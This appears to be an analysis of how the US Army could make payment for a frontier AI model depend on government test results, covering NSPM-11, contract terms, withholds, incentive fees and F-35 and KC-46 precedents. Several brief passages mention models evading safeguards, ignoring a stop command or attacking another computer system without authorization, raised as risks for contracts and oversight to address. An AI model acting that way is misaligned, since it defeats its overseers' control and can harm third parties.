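NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the work of showing that a system meets its specification and suits its use. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until about October 3, to submit the methods to two White House officials. The methods were to cover the initial check that a system conforms and the later upkeep of high-security systems.

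It is not publicly known whether they met the deadline. There has been no announcement, but officials could have submitted everything on time without one, since the memorandum calls for "appropriate classification levels" and for publication only where appropriate, after review.

These methods are the most likely source of a common test for frontier models. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's policies, including its assurance standards, to become contract requirements. Until then, the policies direct agencies, not vendors. If the test is classified, a company whose staff lack the clearance to read it cannot sensibly price a performance condition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues more broadly that a standard's value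 depends on the means to verify it.

### From an instruction to a contract term

Suppose the Army wants the right to refuse a new release of its model that fails a test. The table traces the instruction through the contract and gives examples of terms the Army might negotiate.

| Step | What the Army's staff have to do | A term that would bind the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Work statement | Define the task and the conditions of use | The vendor supports two government tests a year |
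| Test plan | Choose metrics, datasets and reasons to retest | The contract incorporates the relevant pages of the plan, by date |
| Deliverable | Obtain a model card, a short account of how the model performs and what it is for | The vendor delivers an updated card with each release |
| Data and model access | Secure the datasets, trained model and data rights that testers need | The vendor provides the listed files, logs and test accounts |
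| Acceptance criterion | Evaluate whether the system works in operation | The Army accepts a release only if it passes the 473-image test |

The requirements in the middle column bind the staff, at least where the manual applies, but not the vendor. A program manager who fails to secure the trained model has violated the manual, but the vendor has done nothing wrong. Testers therefore need to be involved before the Army asks for bids, as the manual calls for. If they first ask for logs after the award, the Army has to buy that access from a company that no longer faces competition.

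Incorporating a test plan into the contract creates a problem because test plans change. The manual expects the independent dataset to grow more comprehensive over time, which is good testing practice, but a model could then pass in its first year and fail in its second without getting any worse. The vendor will want to freeze the dataset at signing. One reasonable compromise is to use a fixed set of unseen images for acceptance and the growing set to decide where the Army can safely use the model.

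The last row hides the largest gap. An operational test judges the whole system, including its users, whereas the vendor in this example supplies only the model. The guidebook lists several sources of failure that testers should try to tell apart:

- training or test data that do not represent the mission
- faulty decision algorithms
- inaccurate information going into those algorithms
- poor integration of the AI into the larger system
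- trouble between people and machine that stems from a flawed plan for using it

The vendor could fairly be held responsible for the second, the fourth may be the prime contractor's fault, and the fifth is probably the Army's own. A clause that cuts the vendor's pay whenever the system fails an operational test would penalize it for all five. The Army needs instruments that record the model's inputs and how it reached its output, and the guidebook warns that programs that want these instruments have to contract for them.

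According to the guidebook, programs should also expect to adjust their thresholds as testers learn more about an AI system. A program may accept a shortfall on one measure in return for better results on another, provided the mission still succeeds. If the Army's program manager decides that 98 percent detection is enough because the model is unusually fast, the contracting officer still has to modify the 99 percent threshold in the contract. Until then, a vendor that achieves 98 percent fails the requirement.

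### When the vendor keeps the model closed

The manual directs testers to help the program manager obtain the developer's training and validation data, the developer's computing environment, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the settings that controlled the model's training. The trained parameters, or weights, are among a frontier developer's most valuable secrets.

If a vendor promised access in the contract and then withholds it, it has failed to perform, and the contracting officer can use the ordinary remedies. Without that promise, the vendor may refuse. A commercial contract probably won't include one, because FAR Part 12 limits the technical information that officials may demand. On the department's side, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may approve exceptions to the manual for systems on the office's oversight list, which let those programs proceed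 without the evidence.

For a performance trigger, however, the weights are probably less important than testers' lists suggest. The Army can count missed vehicles without seeing inside the model, as long as it can run the right version on its own images and keep the logs. Inspecting the model becomes valuable when the Army wants to predict performance in places it has not tested. The guidebook notes that such predictions depend on whether the system made its decisions for the right reasons. A model that recognizes trucks partly by the road beneath them would do well on highways and badly in open desert, and a pass rate from highway images would not reveal that weakness.

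Access also has a price, and the guidebook proposes finding it by asking vendors for bids at several levels of data sharing. The Army might receive one bid that includes only logs and a more expensive one that lets its testers examine the model on the vendor's premises. Testers could then estimate how much testing the extra access would save. This seems better than demanding full access, because a reluctant vendor could still sell part of what the testers want.

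### When a hosted model changes after the test

Many vendors run their models on their own servers and send customers only the output. Such a vendor can replace the model, alter its standing instructions or tighten a filter without the customer installing anything, and the Army may not learn that its test result is out of date.

The manual calls for a monitoring plan that identifies changes to the system or its surroundings, and for records of data and model versions. It also calls for testers to support the ability to return to an earlier version when performance becomes problematic. None of this works on a hosted model unless the vendor cooperates. For example, the Army can return to an earlier version only if the vendor still runs it.

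NSPM-11 calls for a ban on unapproved modifications, which is hard to enforce if the buyer cannot detect a breach. A practical contract would require the vendor to label every output with a version number, keep the approved version available for a stated period and give notice before retiring it. The Army could also run the same few hundred reference images every week and check whether the answers change. This check would miss small changes, and it would raise some false alarms if the model's answers vary from run to run. A model that runs on the Army's own hardware is easier to keep unchanged, since a new version arrives only when someone installs it.

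### Fewer people to check the tests

Contracts that depend on government tests require government staff to do the testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the services' operational tests and reports to Congress, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive). He also ended the office's contractor support. In his memo, Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant and nonessential work. He argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

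Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who runs a robotics center at George Mason University, described the office as the last gate before a technology reaches the field.

The services' own agencies run most operational tests, and the director's staff mainly review their plans and results, so Hegseth had a point about duplication. The review exists, however, because those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, which is a conflict of interest. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. But the Senate committee's draft would give the office a new job, making sure that autonomous and AI systems still work when adversaries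 adapt.

Even fewer staff advise on responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that their office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026.

For contracts, the most immediate risk is delay. If the Army can refuse a release that fails its test, but no one is available to run the test for five months, the vendor must wait that long to learn whether its finished product will be accepted. The contract should set a deadline for the government's test and state what happens if the government misses it. One option is to accept the vendor's own results provisionally, although the evidence would then come from the party that gains most from a pass.

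### A Senate bill that would reach vendors directly

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a more direct route. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue regulations that oblige large AI contractors to report to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the main duties:

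- Companies would disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting.
- They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.
- They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery.
- They would report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

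The bill is only a proposal, and as Vincent describes it, it sets no performance threshold and ties no payment to the reports. It would be useful to a contracting officer as a source of evidence, because the program would learn of misbehavior in a vendor's other deployments that its own tests might never provoke, and could order a new test in response. The weak point is that the seven-day clock starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, and a vendor with a payment at stake would have reason to delay that judgment.

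The duties would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement would meet that threshold based on its ceiling, but not based on the money committed at award, so whether a company has to report could depend on how the deal's value is counted, which is still unsettled.

### The British rulebook

The UK Ministry of Defence took a more unified approach in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook whose first part contains mandatory directions. JSP 936 covers AI from planning through use and disposal, and requires the ministry's main organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The Pentagon spreads comparable duties over a manual, a weapons directive and several sets of advice.

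But the British rulebook also binds only the ministry's own people. A supplier has to meet its standards only where the ministry has written them into the contract, so a British project team that wants a vendor's test records has to negotiate for them, as the US Army would.

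## Making payment depend on test results

Depending on the payment terms, a vendor may lose very little by failing a test in its contract. Suppose the Army buys its vehicle-finding model for $100 million and wants part of that sum to depend on whether the model finds 99 percent of vehicles. The contracting officer can tie payment to the test before delivery, at acceptance or during use, with different legal limits at each stage.

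### Money before delivery

A performance-based payment is money the government advances during the work, once the vendor reaches an agreed milestone. The Army later deducts it from the price, so the milestone affects when the vendor gets the money but not the total. If the price is $100 million and the vendor has already received $60 million when the Army accepts the model, the Army owes another $40 million. A vendor that borrows at 6 percent saves $3.6 million in interest by getting that $60 million a year early, which is roughly the size of the incentive.

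Under the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Performance-Based Payments* (2026), each milestone must be a necessary part of the work, and the contract must describe what counts as success. Neither signing the contract nor the passage of time qualifies. Total advances may not exceed 90 percent of the price, and the government can recover them in full if the vendor defaults. The contracting officer may not approve a payment until the vendor has reached the milestone, so its wording matters. A milestone that requires the model to pass the 299-image trial, rather than just complete it, would prevent payment for a model that misses half the trucks.

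These payments may not reward a vendor for exceeding the contract's requirements, and they do not apply to commercial purchases. The Army would have to use commercial interim payments instead for an off-the-shelf model. Defense officers have followed the Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 32* (2026) since February, and it sets a standard of 14 days for making either kind of payment.

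### Sharing costs and paying for results

An incentive fee changes the vendor's profit by a formula. In the version that the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026) describes, the parties agree at the outset on a target cost, a target profit, a price ceiling and a way of sharing any difference in cost:

profit = target profit + vendor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

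The Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026) suggests starting negotiations with an even split and a ceiling of 120 percent of target cost. If the Army's model has a target cost of $90 million, the ceiling is $108 million.

| Actual cost | Profit under the formula | Price the Army pays | Vendor's actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $84 million | $13 million | $97 million | $13 million |
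| $90 million | $10 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $5 million | $105 million | $5 million |
| $110 million | $0 | $108 million (the ceiling) | a loss of $2 million |

Once costs pass $106 million, the vendor pays every further dollar itself.

So far the formula rewards only thrift, and a vendor could raise its profit by skimping on training data. A performance incentive adds a third term:

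profit = target profit + vendor's share × (target cost − actual cost) + rate × (measured performance − target performance)

Suppose the minimum is still 99 percent, the target is 99.5 percent and the rate is $0.6 million for each tenth of a percentage point. A vendor that spends $100 million and reaches 99.8 percent, three tenths above the target, earns $10 million − $5 million + $1.8 million, or $6.8 million.

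The two incentives interact. Because the Army pays half of any extra cost, a vendor that spends an extra $1 million loses only $0.5 million of profit. It will therefore spend up to $1.2 million to gain a tenth of a point that earns it $0.6 million. Under a firm fixed price, it would stop at $0.6 million. The Army should set the sharing ratio before it decides how much to offer for accuracy.

Such a bonus is erratic when the test is short. In a 299-image test, one missed vehicle lowers the measured rate by a third of a percentage point and the profit by $2 million. In a 2,550-image test, one miss lowers the profit by about $240,000.

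The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.402-2 Performance incentives* requires contracts to be as specific as possible about test conditions, instruments and the interpretation of data. Officials must take care not to reward or penalize a vendor for parts that the government supplies, such as the Army's camera. The parties must also agree explicitly on how contract changes affect the incentive, so for an AI model they must settle what happens when a new version arrives. According to SamSearch's *Cost incentives* (2026), a summary of a neighboring rule, a contract with any other kind of incentive must also include a cost incentive or a limit on costs. The Army could not offer an accuracy bonus on a contract with neither.

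The U.S. Code's *Weapon system design* section lets the Pentagon impose penalties as well as pay bonuses for reliability and maintainability in contracts to develop or produce a weapon system, including its embedded software. The contract must describe the data and metrics in detail, and the Pentagon must notify the defense committees in Congress. A model inside an attack drone would probably qualify, but one that only helps analysts probably would not. The statute does not mention safety behavior. Drafters could cover some of it by, for example, making the success rate of the stop command a reliability specification, but honest reporting would be hard to specify this way.

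### Fees for what nobody can count

An award fee depends on an official's rating, so it can cover conduct that has no agreed metric, such as how candidly the vendor reports failures or how well it helps investigators. The Department of War forbids officials from using a cost-plus-award-fee contract to avoid developing objective targets. Because the detection rate can be measured, any fee tied to it should be set by a formula instead of a rating.

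On those contracts, officers must normally keep at least 40 percent of the award fee for the final evaluation, or at least $4 million of a $10 million pool. The base fee, which the vendor earns regardless of its ratings, may not exceed 3 percent of estimated cost. The department's sample scorecard is for ship designers, with 40 percent of the weight on quality and 30 percent each on timeliness and cost control, so an AI program would have to write its own.

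Defense contracts with award fees must already include a clause that ties the fee to safety. If a contractor's gross negligence or reckless disregard causes death or serious injury to government personnel, the contracting officer must consider reducing or denying the fee for that period and recovering what the government has already paid. Fault must be established by a conviction, a civil or administrative finding or, for firms beyond the reach of US courts, a Pentagon investigation. The clause is a poor fit for most AI misbehavior because a model that ignores a stop command without hurting anyone would not trigger it.

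### Refusing or discounting a model that fails

Standard inspection clauses let the government reject a product that does not conform to the contract, require the vendor to correct it at its own expense, or accept it at a lower price. Rejection has the largest financial effect because the Army owes nothing for the product until the vendor delivers one that conforms, but it also leaves the Army without a model.

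A price cut is better when the model falls short but is still useful. Suppose the model finds 98 percent of vehicles, and the Army has to spend $3 million a year on analysts to recheck images during a two-year license. That would justify a cut of about $6 million. The parties can avoid a later argument by listing prices for different results in the contract.

Once the government accepts a product, it loses most of these rights. Unless it has a warranty, it can generally reopen the matter only for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. A warranty is the vendor's promise that the product will keep meeting its specification for a stated period, with repair, replacement or a refund if it does not. For the Army's model, a sensible warranty would cover the approved version under the listed conditions but exclude failures caused by new enemy camouflage. The vendor would usually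 pay only for the remedy. Standard commercial terms ordinarily exclude liability for consequential damages, so the Army could not bill the vendor for a truck it lost because the model missed an ambush.

### Liquidated damages

Liquidated damages are a sum, usually per day, that the parties fix in advance as compensation for late performance. The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.501 Policy* (2026) allows officers to use them only when delay is likely to cause harm that would be hard to estimate or prove. It requires the rate to be "a reasonable forecast of just compensation" and states that the damages are not punitive or negative performance incentives. If the forecast was unreasonable and excessive, courts and boards treat the sum as an unenforceable penalty, as the law firm Cohen Seglias explains.

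These limits keep the damages small. If the Army has to keep 20 contract analysts at $500 a day each because a model is late, the damages come to $10,000 a day, or $900,000 for a 90-day delay. The Army could not charge $15 million for the same delay just to pressure the vendor.

A model that arrives on time but fails its test raises a further problem, because it performs poorly but isn't late. The contract can address this by setting a deadline for passing the test, but the Army's own testers may then cause the delay. The codified rule on delivery incentives, quoted on the federal contracting website Wifcon, calls for the parties to specify what happens when the government is responsible for a delay, and a damages clause needs the same provision.

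### A $15 million withhold

A withhold can be larger than liquidated damages, and the sum need not be a forecast of harm, as long as the contract makes it part of the price for a model that passes. For example, the Army could pay $85 million when it accepts the model for limited use and withhold $15 million until the model passes the zero-failure test of 299 images. In an OT, the parties can write the withhold directly into the agreement. In a commercial FAR contract, officers may not alter the standard payment paragraph, so it is probably safer to make passing the test a separate $15 million item with its own acceptance criterion.

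If R is the model's true reliability, the average amount the vendor can expect from one attempt is

expected release = $15 million × R²⁹⁹

The expected payment is about $3.35 million for a model at 99.5 percent and about $11.1 million for one at 99.9 percent. The 99.5 percent model meets the Army's requirement, yet its vendor can expect to lose almost $12 million. The table compares this test with four alternatives. In the graded version, the Army releases $15 million for no misses, $10 million for one and $5 million for two.

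| Expected release, in millions of dollars | Model at 99% | Model at 99.5% | Model at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 images, no misses, one attempt | 0.7 | 3.4 | 11.1 |
| Same test, up to five attempts without changing the model | 3.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| 299 images, graded payment | 3.4 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| 473 images, one miss allowed | 0.7 | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| 2,550 images, 17 misses allowed | 0.7 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

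Retests and graded payments are both fairer to the good vendor, but they also pay much more for a model that is only at the threshold. The 2,550-image test releases nearly all the money for the better models without raising the payment for the borderline one.

The terms also change which improvements are worth making. Under the short test, raising the model from 99 to 99.5 percent brings in $2.6 million, and raising it from there to 99.9 percent brings in another $7.8 million. Under the longest test, the first improvement is worth $12.8 million and the second only $1.4 million. If the Army has little use for anything beyond 99.5 percent, the short test attaches the larger reward to the less useful improvement.

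Vendors will include the expected loss in their bids. Suppose a vendor with a 99.5 percent model needs to receive $100 million on average to take the job, and the withhold stays at $15 million. It would bid $111.7 million under the single short test, $107.0 million with graded payments, $104.2 million with five attempts and $101.4 million under the 2,550-image test. The longest test cuts the bid by about $10 million compared with the shortest but takes 2,251 more images, so the Army saves money if each extra image costs less than about $4,500 to collect and label.

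The contract also needs an end date for the withhold. Without one, a vendor that keeps failing can argue that it is allowed to keep trying, and a vendor whose test the Army keeps postponing has no clear right to the money.

### The fixed-price default

President Trump's April 2026 order, which made fixed-price contracts the default, makes some of these tools easier to use than others. The order also counts "contracts that tie profit to performance-based metrics when appropriate" as fixed-price. It gave agency heads 90 days to try to renegotiate their ten largest contracts of other types, with some exceptions.

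In June, *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia et al., 2026) turned the order into contracting rules. From July 15, the head of the agency must approve a written justification for most contracts of other types that reach the order's threshold. The requirement also covers contracts that pay a fixed sum for a stated amount of effort, because they do not commit the vendor to a result. It applies to existing contracts that had at least 18 months left in July, though officials have until July 2027 to complete the paperwork.

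The most useful provision for performance conditions exempts fixed-price incentive contracts from this justification if their incentives depend solely on factors other than cost. The Army could therefore add an accuracy bonus to a fixed price without going to the head of the agency, although a lower official would still have to sign a finding that the incentive serves the government's interest. The exemption does not mention the cost-sharing formula, so it is less clear whether contracts that use the formula are covered.

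The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026), expects contractors to see more fixed-price contracts and orders. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, notes in *New Executive Order Directs Federal Agencies to Default to Firm Fixed-Price Contracts* (2026) that earlier administrations adopted similar policies with mixed results. A fixed price does not by itself reward a good model, because the vendor keeps whatever it saves, including by doing the minimum. The test therefore still has to define what the Army is buying.

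### Paying the vendor out of savings

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed a more radical OT, worth up to $100 million in the first year, with Red Cell Partners, a Virginia firm that starts and funds technology companies. According to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model*, Red Cell is the prime contractor and covers all the upfront costs. Its portfolio companies earn revenue only if they can prove their AI saved the department money. A Red Cell spokesperson gave the hypothetical example of an "audit agent" that would let the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts, with the company taking a percentage of the savings.

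The payment works like the cost-sharing formula with a target profit of zero:

vendor's payment = vendor's share × (what the department would have spent − what it now spends)

Under a shared-savings arrangement, the vendor receives a share of any reduction in the customer's costs and nothing if those costs rise. In one example in Red Cell's *Shared Savings*, the department spends $9 million less on temporary contracts while companies dispute an award. At a 20 percent share, the vendor receives $1.8 million and the department keeps $7.2 million.

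A second example shows how much the calculated savings depend on the baseline. Red Cell proposes replacing audit contracts worth $62 million with an AI-assisted service costing $24.8 million. The vendor would receive 30 percent of the $37.2 million difference, or about $11 million, leaving the government about $26 million. Red Cell describes the vendor's $11 million as a total for the contract term but the government's $26 million as an annual saving, though both come from the same subtraction. Whoever verifies the savings will also have to decide whether the department would have cut those contracts anyway, which is quite possible after the Pentagon's large cuts to consulting.

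The arrangement puts a lot of risk on the vendor. In Red Cell's *Defense Contracting Is Broken. We Want to Fix It*, the firm's chief executive promises that vendors who don't deliver "don't get paid". But delivery here means lower spending, and an audit agent that overlooks half the errors could save as much as a careful one, at least until someone finds the errors. A buyer that cared about accuracy or safety would need to withhold the vendor's share until the system had also passed a test. A department official told Vincent that the Pentagon would judge the pilot on mission outcomes as well as cost efficiency and feasibility, but these criteria may not be conditions of payment.

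This payment model also suits some uses far better than others. It works better for audits and paperwork, where existing costs can be reduced. An AI system that finds vehicles nobody was finding before might be very valuable without saving any money.

### Subscriptions and service credits

All of these tools are weaker when the Army has already paid. Many AI products are subscriptions, and a customer that pays for a year in advance has no later payment to withhold. If the model deteriorates during that year, the Army has to ask for its money back. A federal statute restricts advance payments, and DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 26-13* lists it among the laws that the rewritten financing rules retain. But the rules allow for advance payments on commercial purchases, and the Department of War sets a 30-day standard for making them. The Army could reduce the problem by paying monthly or quarterly,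 but it would lose any discount for paying early.

A contract can also use service credits, which automatically reduce the bill when a service falls below an agreed level. Suppose the Army pays $2 million a month for a hosted version of its model. Each month, analysts check the model's results on 500 randomly chosen images that each contain a vehicle. If the model missed the vehicle in seven or more images, the Army gets a 10 percent credit, or $200,000.

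A vendor whose model is 99.5 percent reliable would owe the credit in about 1 percent of months, or roughly $30,000 a year. At 98 percent reliability, it would owe the credit in about 87 percent of months, or $2.1 million a year. The rule is lenient toward a model just below the requirement, because the Army takes money only when the evidence of a shortfall is fairly strong. That seems reasonable for a monthly check on a model that has already passed an acceptance test.

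A credit against future bills is worthless to a customer that leaves, so the contract should require the vendor to pay out unused credits in cash when the contract ends. The Army also needs to keep its other remedies. If credits are the sole remedy, the vendor could supply a poor model all year and lose only 10 percent of its fee. That penalty would be inadequate for a serious safety failure, such as an unauthorized attack on another computer system, and the Army would want the right to stop paying and shut off the model.

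### Higher prices and fewer bidders

A fair objection to conditional payment is that risk-averse firms will charge more or stay away. The bids calculated above assumed a vendor that cares only about its average payment. A small company that could not survive a $15 million shortfall would ask for more than $111.7 million or not bid at all. A very large one might decide that the contract is not worth the trouble. The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation already accounts for this problem. A vendor that takes on a major share of the cost risk should have a target profit to match, and officers must consider the effect on prices and competition before they use liquidated damages. Paying only from savings limits participation even more, because it suits firms whose investors can finance months of unpaid work.

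Making payment depend on the test raises the vendor's bid but not the Army's average cost. The vendor that bids $111.7 million still collects $100 million on average, because the Army pays more than that when the model passes and less when it fails. The condition also helps the Army choose between vendors. Under the 2,550-image test, a vendor that knows its model is only 99 percent reliable has to bid about $114.3 million to break even, while a rival at 99.5 percent has to bid about $101.4 million. Without the condition, both could bid $100 million, and the Army could not tell from the bids which model was more reliable.

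This reply holds only if there is more than one vendor and the vendors know how good their models are. Only a few companies sell frontier models, and if one refuses the terms, the Army may have no competition left. The Army would then do better to put less money at stake on a better test. With a $5 million withhold on the 2,550-image test, a vendor gains about $4.3 million by improving its model from 99 to 99.5 percent, compared with $2.6 million under the original clause. Once its model reaches 99.5 percent, its expected loss is under $0.5 million instead of nearly $12 million.

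## What withheld payments, fees and warranties did in past weapons programs

A conditional payment protects the Army only if the Army withholds the money when the model fails. On several large weapons programs, officials had the right to withhold payment but paid anyway, or they accepted a product that did not work and held back a small part of the price. The public record, much of it from GAO audits, is best for the F-35 fighter, the KC-46 tanker, the award fees of the early 2000s, and the warranties that Congress once required on most major weapons.

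### F-35s without working software

New F-35s come with Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software that gives the jet more processing power and memory. The software was unstable, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that test pilots could not rely on it to start. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting jets with the upgrade. It also began withholding about $7 million per plane, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Breaking Defense (2024). Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, kept building F-35s at the full rate and parked them at its own sites.

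After a year, the parked jets were themselves a problem, because more than 100 might have ended up on contractor property, where a single accident could damage many of them. In July 2024 the government began accepting jets that were fit only for training. Under the deal, it would withhold about $5 million per jet until Lockheed delivered the combat capability, Air Force Times (2024) reports. Lockheed would get part of the money as it met the release criteria, which included showing that the weapons worked and completing a new central processor.

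By May 2025 the government had accepted 174 such jets, for which withholding at the original rate would total $870 million. In January, however, it had reduced the amount withheld by $1.2 million per jet, to about $3.8 million, because Lockheed had met some criteria, the program office told FlightGlobal. Defense One (2025) reported a cut to $1.2 million, which is probably a misreading of the same change. The government still held most of the money in July 2025, and The Star's *Lockheed clears F-35s jets over late software improvements* (2025) quotes a plan to release it in steps into 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* found that the newer jets still could not fly in combat in June 2026.

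Officials had fairly concrete criteria and mostly held to them, yet they waited years for a usable upgrade. The $5 million withheld per jet was probably too little to hurry Lockheed. GAO puts procurement at $393.8 billion for about 2,470 jets, or $159 million each, so the withheld amount was around 3 percent. Lockheed also expected to receive the money eventually. If it borrows at 6 percent, a year's wait costs it $300,000 per jet. But withholding more might not have helped much, because some of the delay came from a supplier's immature processor design and from a sensor system that the program did not expect to finish until 2026.

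### Fees for late jets and low readiness

The F-35 production contracts also offered Lockheed a fee for delivering on time, on top of its base profit. A delivery date is among the easiest triggers to measure. In 2024 Lockheed delivered 110 jets, all late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. GAO found that Lockheed still earned a large percentage of the on-time fee for two production lots it delivered between 2021 and 2024.

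The contract allowed this because it paid part of the fee for a jet up to 60 days late, with the amount falling every day. If the amount fell evenly, a jet 30 days late would still earn half.

TR-3 had delayed the next lots so long that Lockheed stood to earn almost none of the fee for them. The program office then changed the contract and moved more than $100 million of the unearned money to software laboratories and more than $100 million to repairs, TR-3 hardware and test equipment. This had some merit, because the money went to problems that the office blamed for the delays. But it also gave Lockheed reason to expect that a missed target would lead to a new negotiation.

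Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engine, had a contract that penalized late delivery. In 2024, it delivered all 123 engines late. The penalties cost it more than $10 million over three lots, but it still earned tens of millions for doing well on quality tests and assembly time. An AI contract with several metrics could fail in the same way if a vendor can offset a bad miss rate with a good score for speed.

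Lockheed told Defense One (2025) that it was investing in "mission-driven business and digital transformation". The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should reevaluate the fees but named no new steps. Lockheed delivered a record 191 jets in 2025, though Bloomberg's *Lockheed’s Record F-35 Jet Deliveries Last Year Come With Caveat* (2026) notes that 93 of them had been due in earlier years.

Lockheed also earns fees for keeping the jets in service. In June 2026 GAO reported that the program office had paid $114 million of the $269 million available for 2020 through 2023, while readiness and supply mostly stagnated or got worse. One fee depended on the full mission capable rate, the share of jets that can perform all their missions. Every quarter, the office and Lockheed adjusted the raw rate for causes outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance the military had postponed. In 19 of 39 measurement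 periods, the adjustment moved Lockheed to a higher payment level.

| Fee, 2020–2023 | Amount paid | GAO's estimate without adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Full mission capable rate | over $55 million | $30 million |
| Supply of parts | over $59 million | $30 million |

GAO found that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, so the problem was the clause itself. Each exclusion may have been fair, but together they produced nearly half the payments. An AI vendor will want similar exclusions for haze or a faulty Army camera. A contract could cap their combined effect.

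The targets were also well below what the military services needed. Program officials explained that Lockheed had a lot of leverage in negotiations and considered the services' requirements out of reach. The 2024 contract dropped the readiness targets. Auditors criticized the Pentagon for paying Lockheed $1.7 billion despite poor performance, according to *Lockheed still paid $1.7 billion despite poor readiness rate of F-35s* (Stassis, 2025).

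The program office also calculated some fees with a formula that differed from the one in the contract and never documented the change. Officials said the contract's formula overstated Lockheed's performance. Lockheed had agreed to the substitute, which paid it about $3.7 million less, but without a signed modification the office would have had trouble proving Lockheed's agreement in a dispute.

### The KC-46 and its cameras

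In 2011 the Air Force hired Boeing to turn its 767 airliner into a refueling tanker. The contract capped what the government would pay for development at $4.9 billion and required Boeing to correct deficiencies at no extra cost to the government. It also required Boeing to deliver 18 tankers by August 2017. The Air Force accepted the first one in January 2019, knowing it had critical deficiencies, according to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019).

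The most prominent deficiency was in the Remote Vision System, the cameras and display that an operator uses to guide the refueling boom. In certain light, the operator cannot see the other aircraft's fuel receptacle clearly, and the boom can scrape the aircraft's skin. That damage can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

The Air Force withheld far more on Boeing's tankers than it later did on the F-35. It could hold back up to $28 million per tanker, about 20 percent of what it owed Boeing (Defense News, 2020), and by January 2020 it was holding about $800 million. In April 2020 it released $882 million on 33 tankers, or nearly $27 million each, close to the maximum.

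In a statement published by Air Force Reserve Command, the Air Force linked the release to the pandemic and to a policy of getting cash to defense companies. Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, said that concern about Boeing's corporate health had played a part. Breaking Defense (2020) reported 159 outstanding deficiencies at the time. The money depended on whether the tankers met their specification, but Boeing received it before that was settled. The Air Force and Boeing were to decide the matter within the next 120 days, according to Airforce Technology.

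Boeing also agreed to a full redesign of the vision system. Aviation Week's *Boeing, USAF Agree On Dramatic KC-46 Remote Vision System Redesign* quotes Roper as saying that the two sides negotiated both agreements simultaneously, so the release may have helped to secure the redesign. But the Air Force gave up its leverage over whether Boeing would finish on time. The Air Force first expected to field the new system in 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Update* later gave the date as 2025. In June 2026, when Boeing had delivered 105 tankers, Aviation Week reported that replacement would start in 2028, nine years after the first delivery.

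The fixed price protected taxpayers much better than it kept the program on schedule. By 2019 the program's estimated total cost had fallen from $51.7 billion to $42.9 billion, while Boeing's losses have since passed $8 billion, according to FlightGlobal. Those losses are about nine times the amount the Air Force released in 2020, but they did not lead to a quick repair.

One reason may be that past losses give a company no incentive to spend more. Under a fixed price, Boeing pays its own costs for a repair and then receives whatever money the government is still withholding. On the first 33 tankers, the government's release of withheld money removed most of that gain. The government was also only partly protected from the cost of the fixes, since the Air Force expected in 2019 to pay more than $300 million toward them. In a January 2022 audit, GAO warned that the Air Force planned to commit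 to the new camera design before all its technologies were ready, which risked further delay and higher costs.

The Air Force has since used future orders as leverage. An official told Defense Daily that the service would commit no money to 75 more tankers until Boeing had a definite path to resolving five critical deficiencies (*Mitigation Or Fix Of Five Cat 1 KC-46A Deficiencies Needed*).

### Award fees before and after 2005

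The F-35 and KC-46 clauses had dates and lists of defects, but award fees depend on an official's judgment. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) concluded that the Pentagon had paid billions of dollars in fees regardless of results. It covered 93 contracts from fiscal years 1999 to 2003, which Government Executive (2006) valued at $51.6 billion, and estimated the award fees at $8 billion.

Four programs accounted for 46 percent of the incentive money in the sample: the Comanche helicopter, the F-22 fighter, a missile-warning satellite system, and the Joint Strike Fighter, which became the F-35. All four were missing their goals, yet their contractors had received most of the available fees.

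GAO blamed the way officials administered the fees. Some rated contractors on criteria that had little to do with cost, schedule or capability. They paid a large share of the fee for work rated "acceptable" or "average" under their own plans. They also let contractors try again for fees they had failed to earn. The Pentagon believed that fees improved performance but had no data to test it, so it is hard to say how contractors responded.

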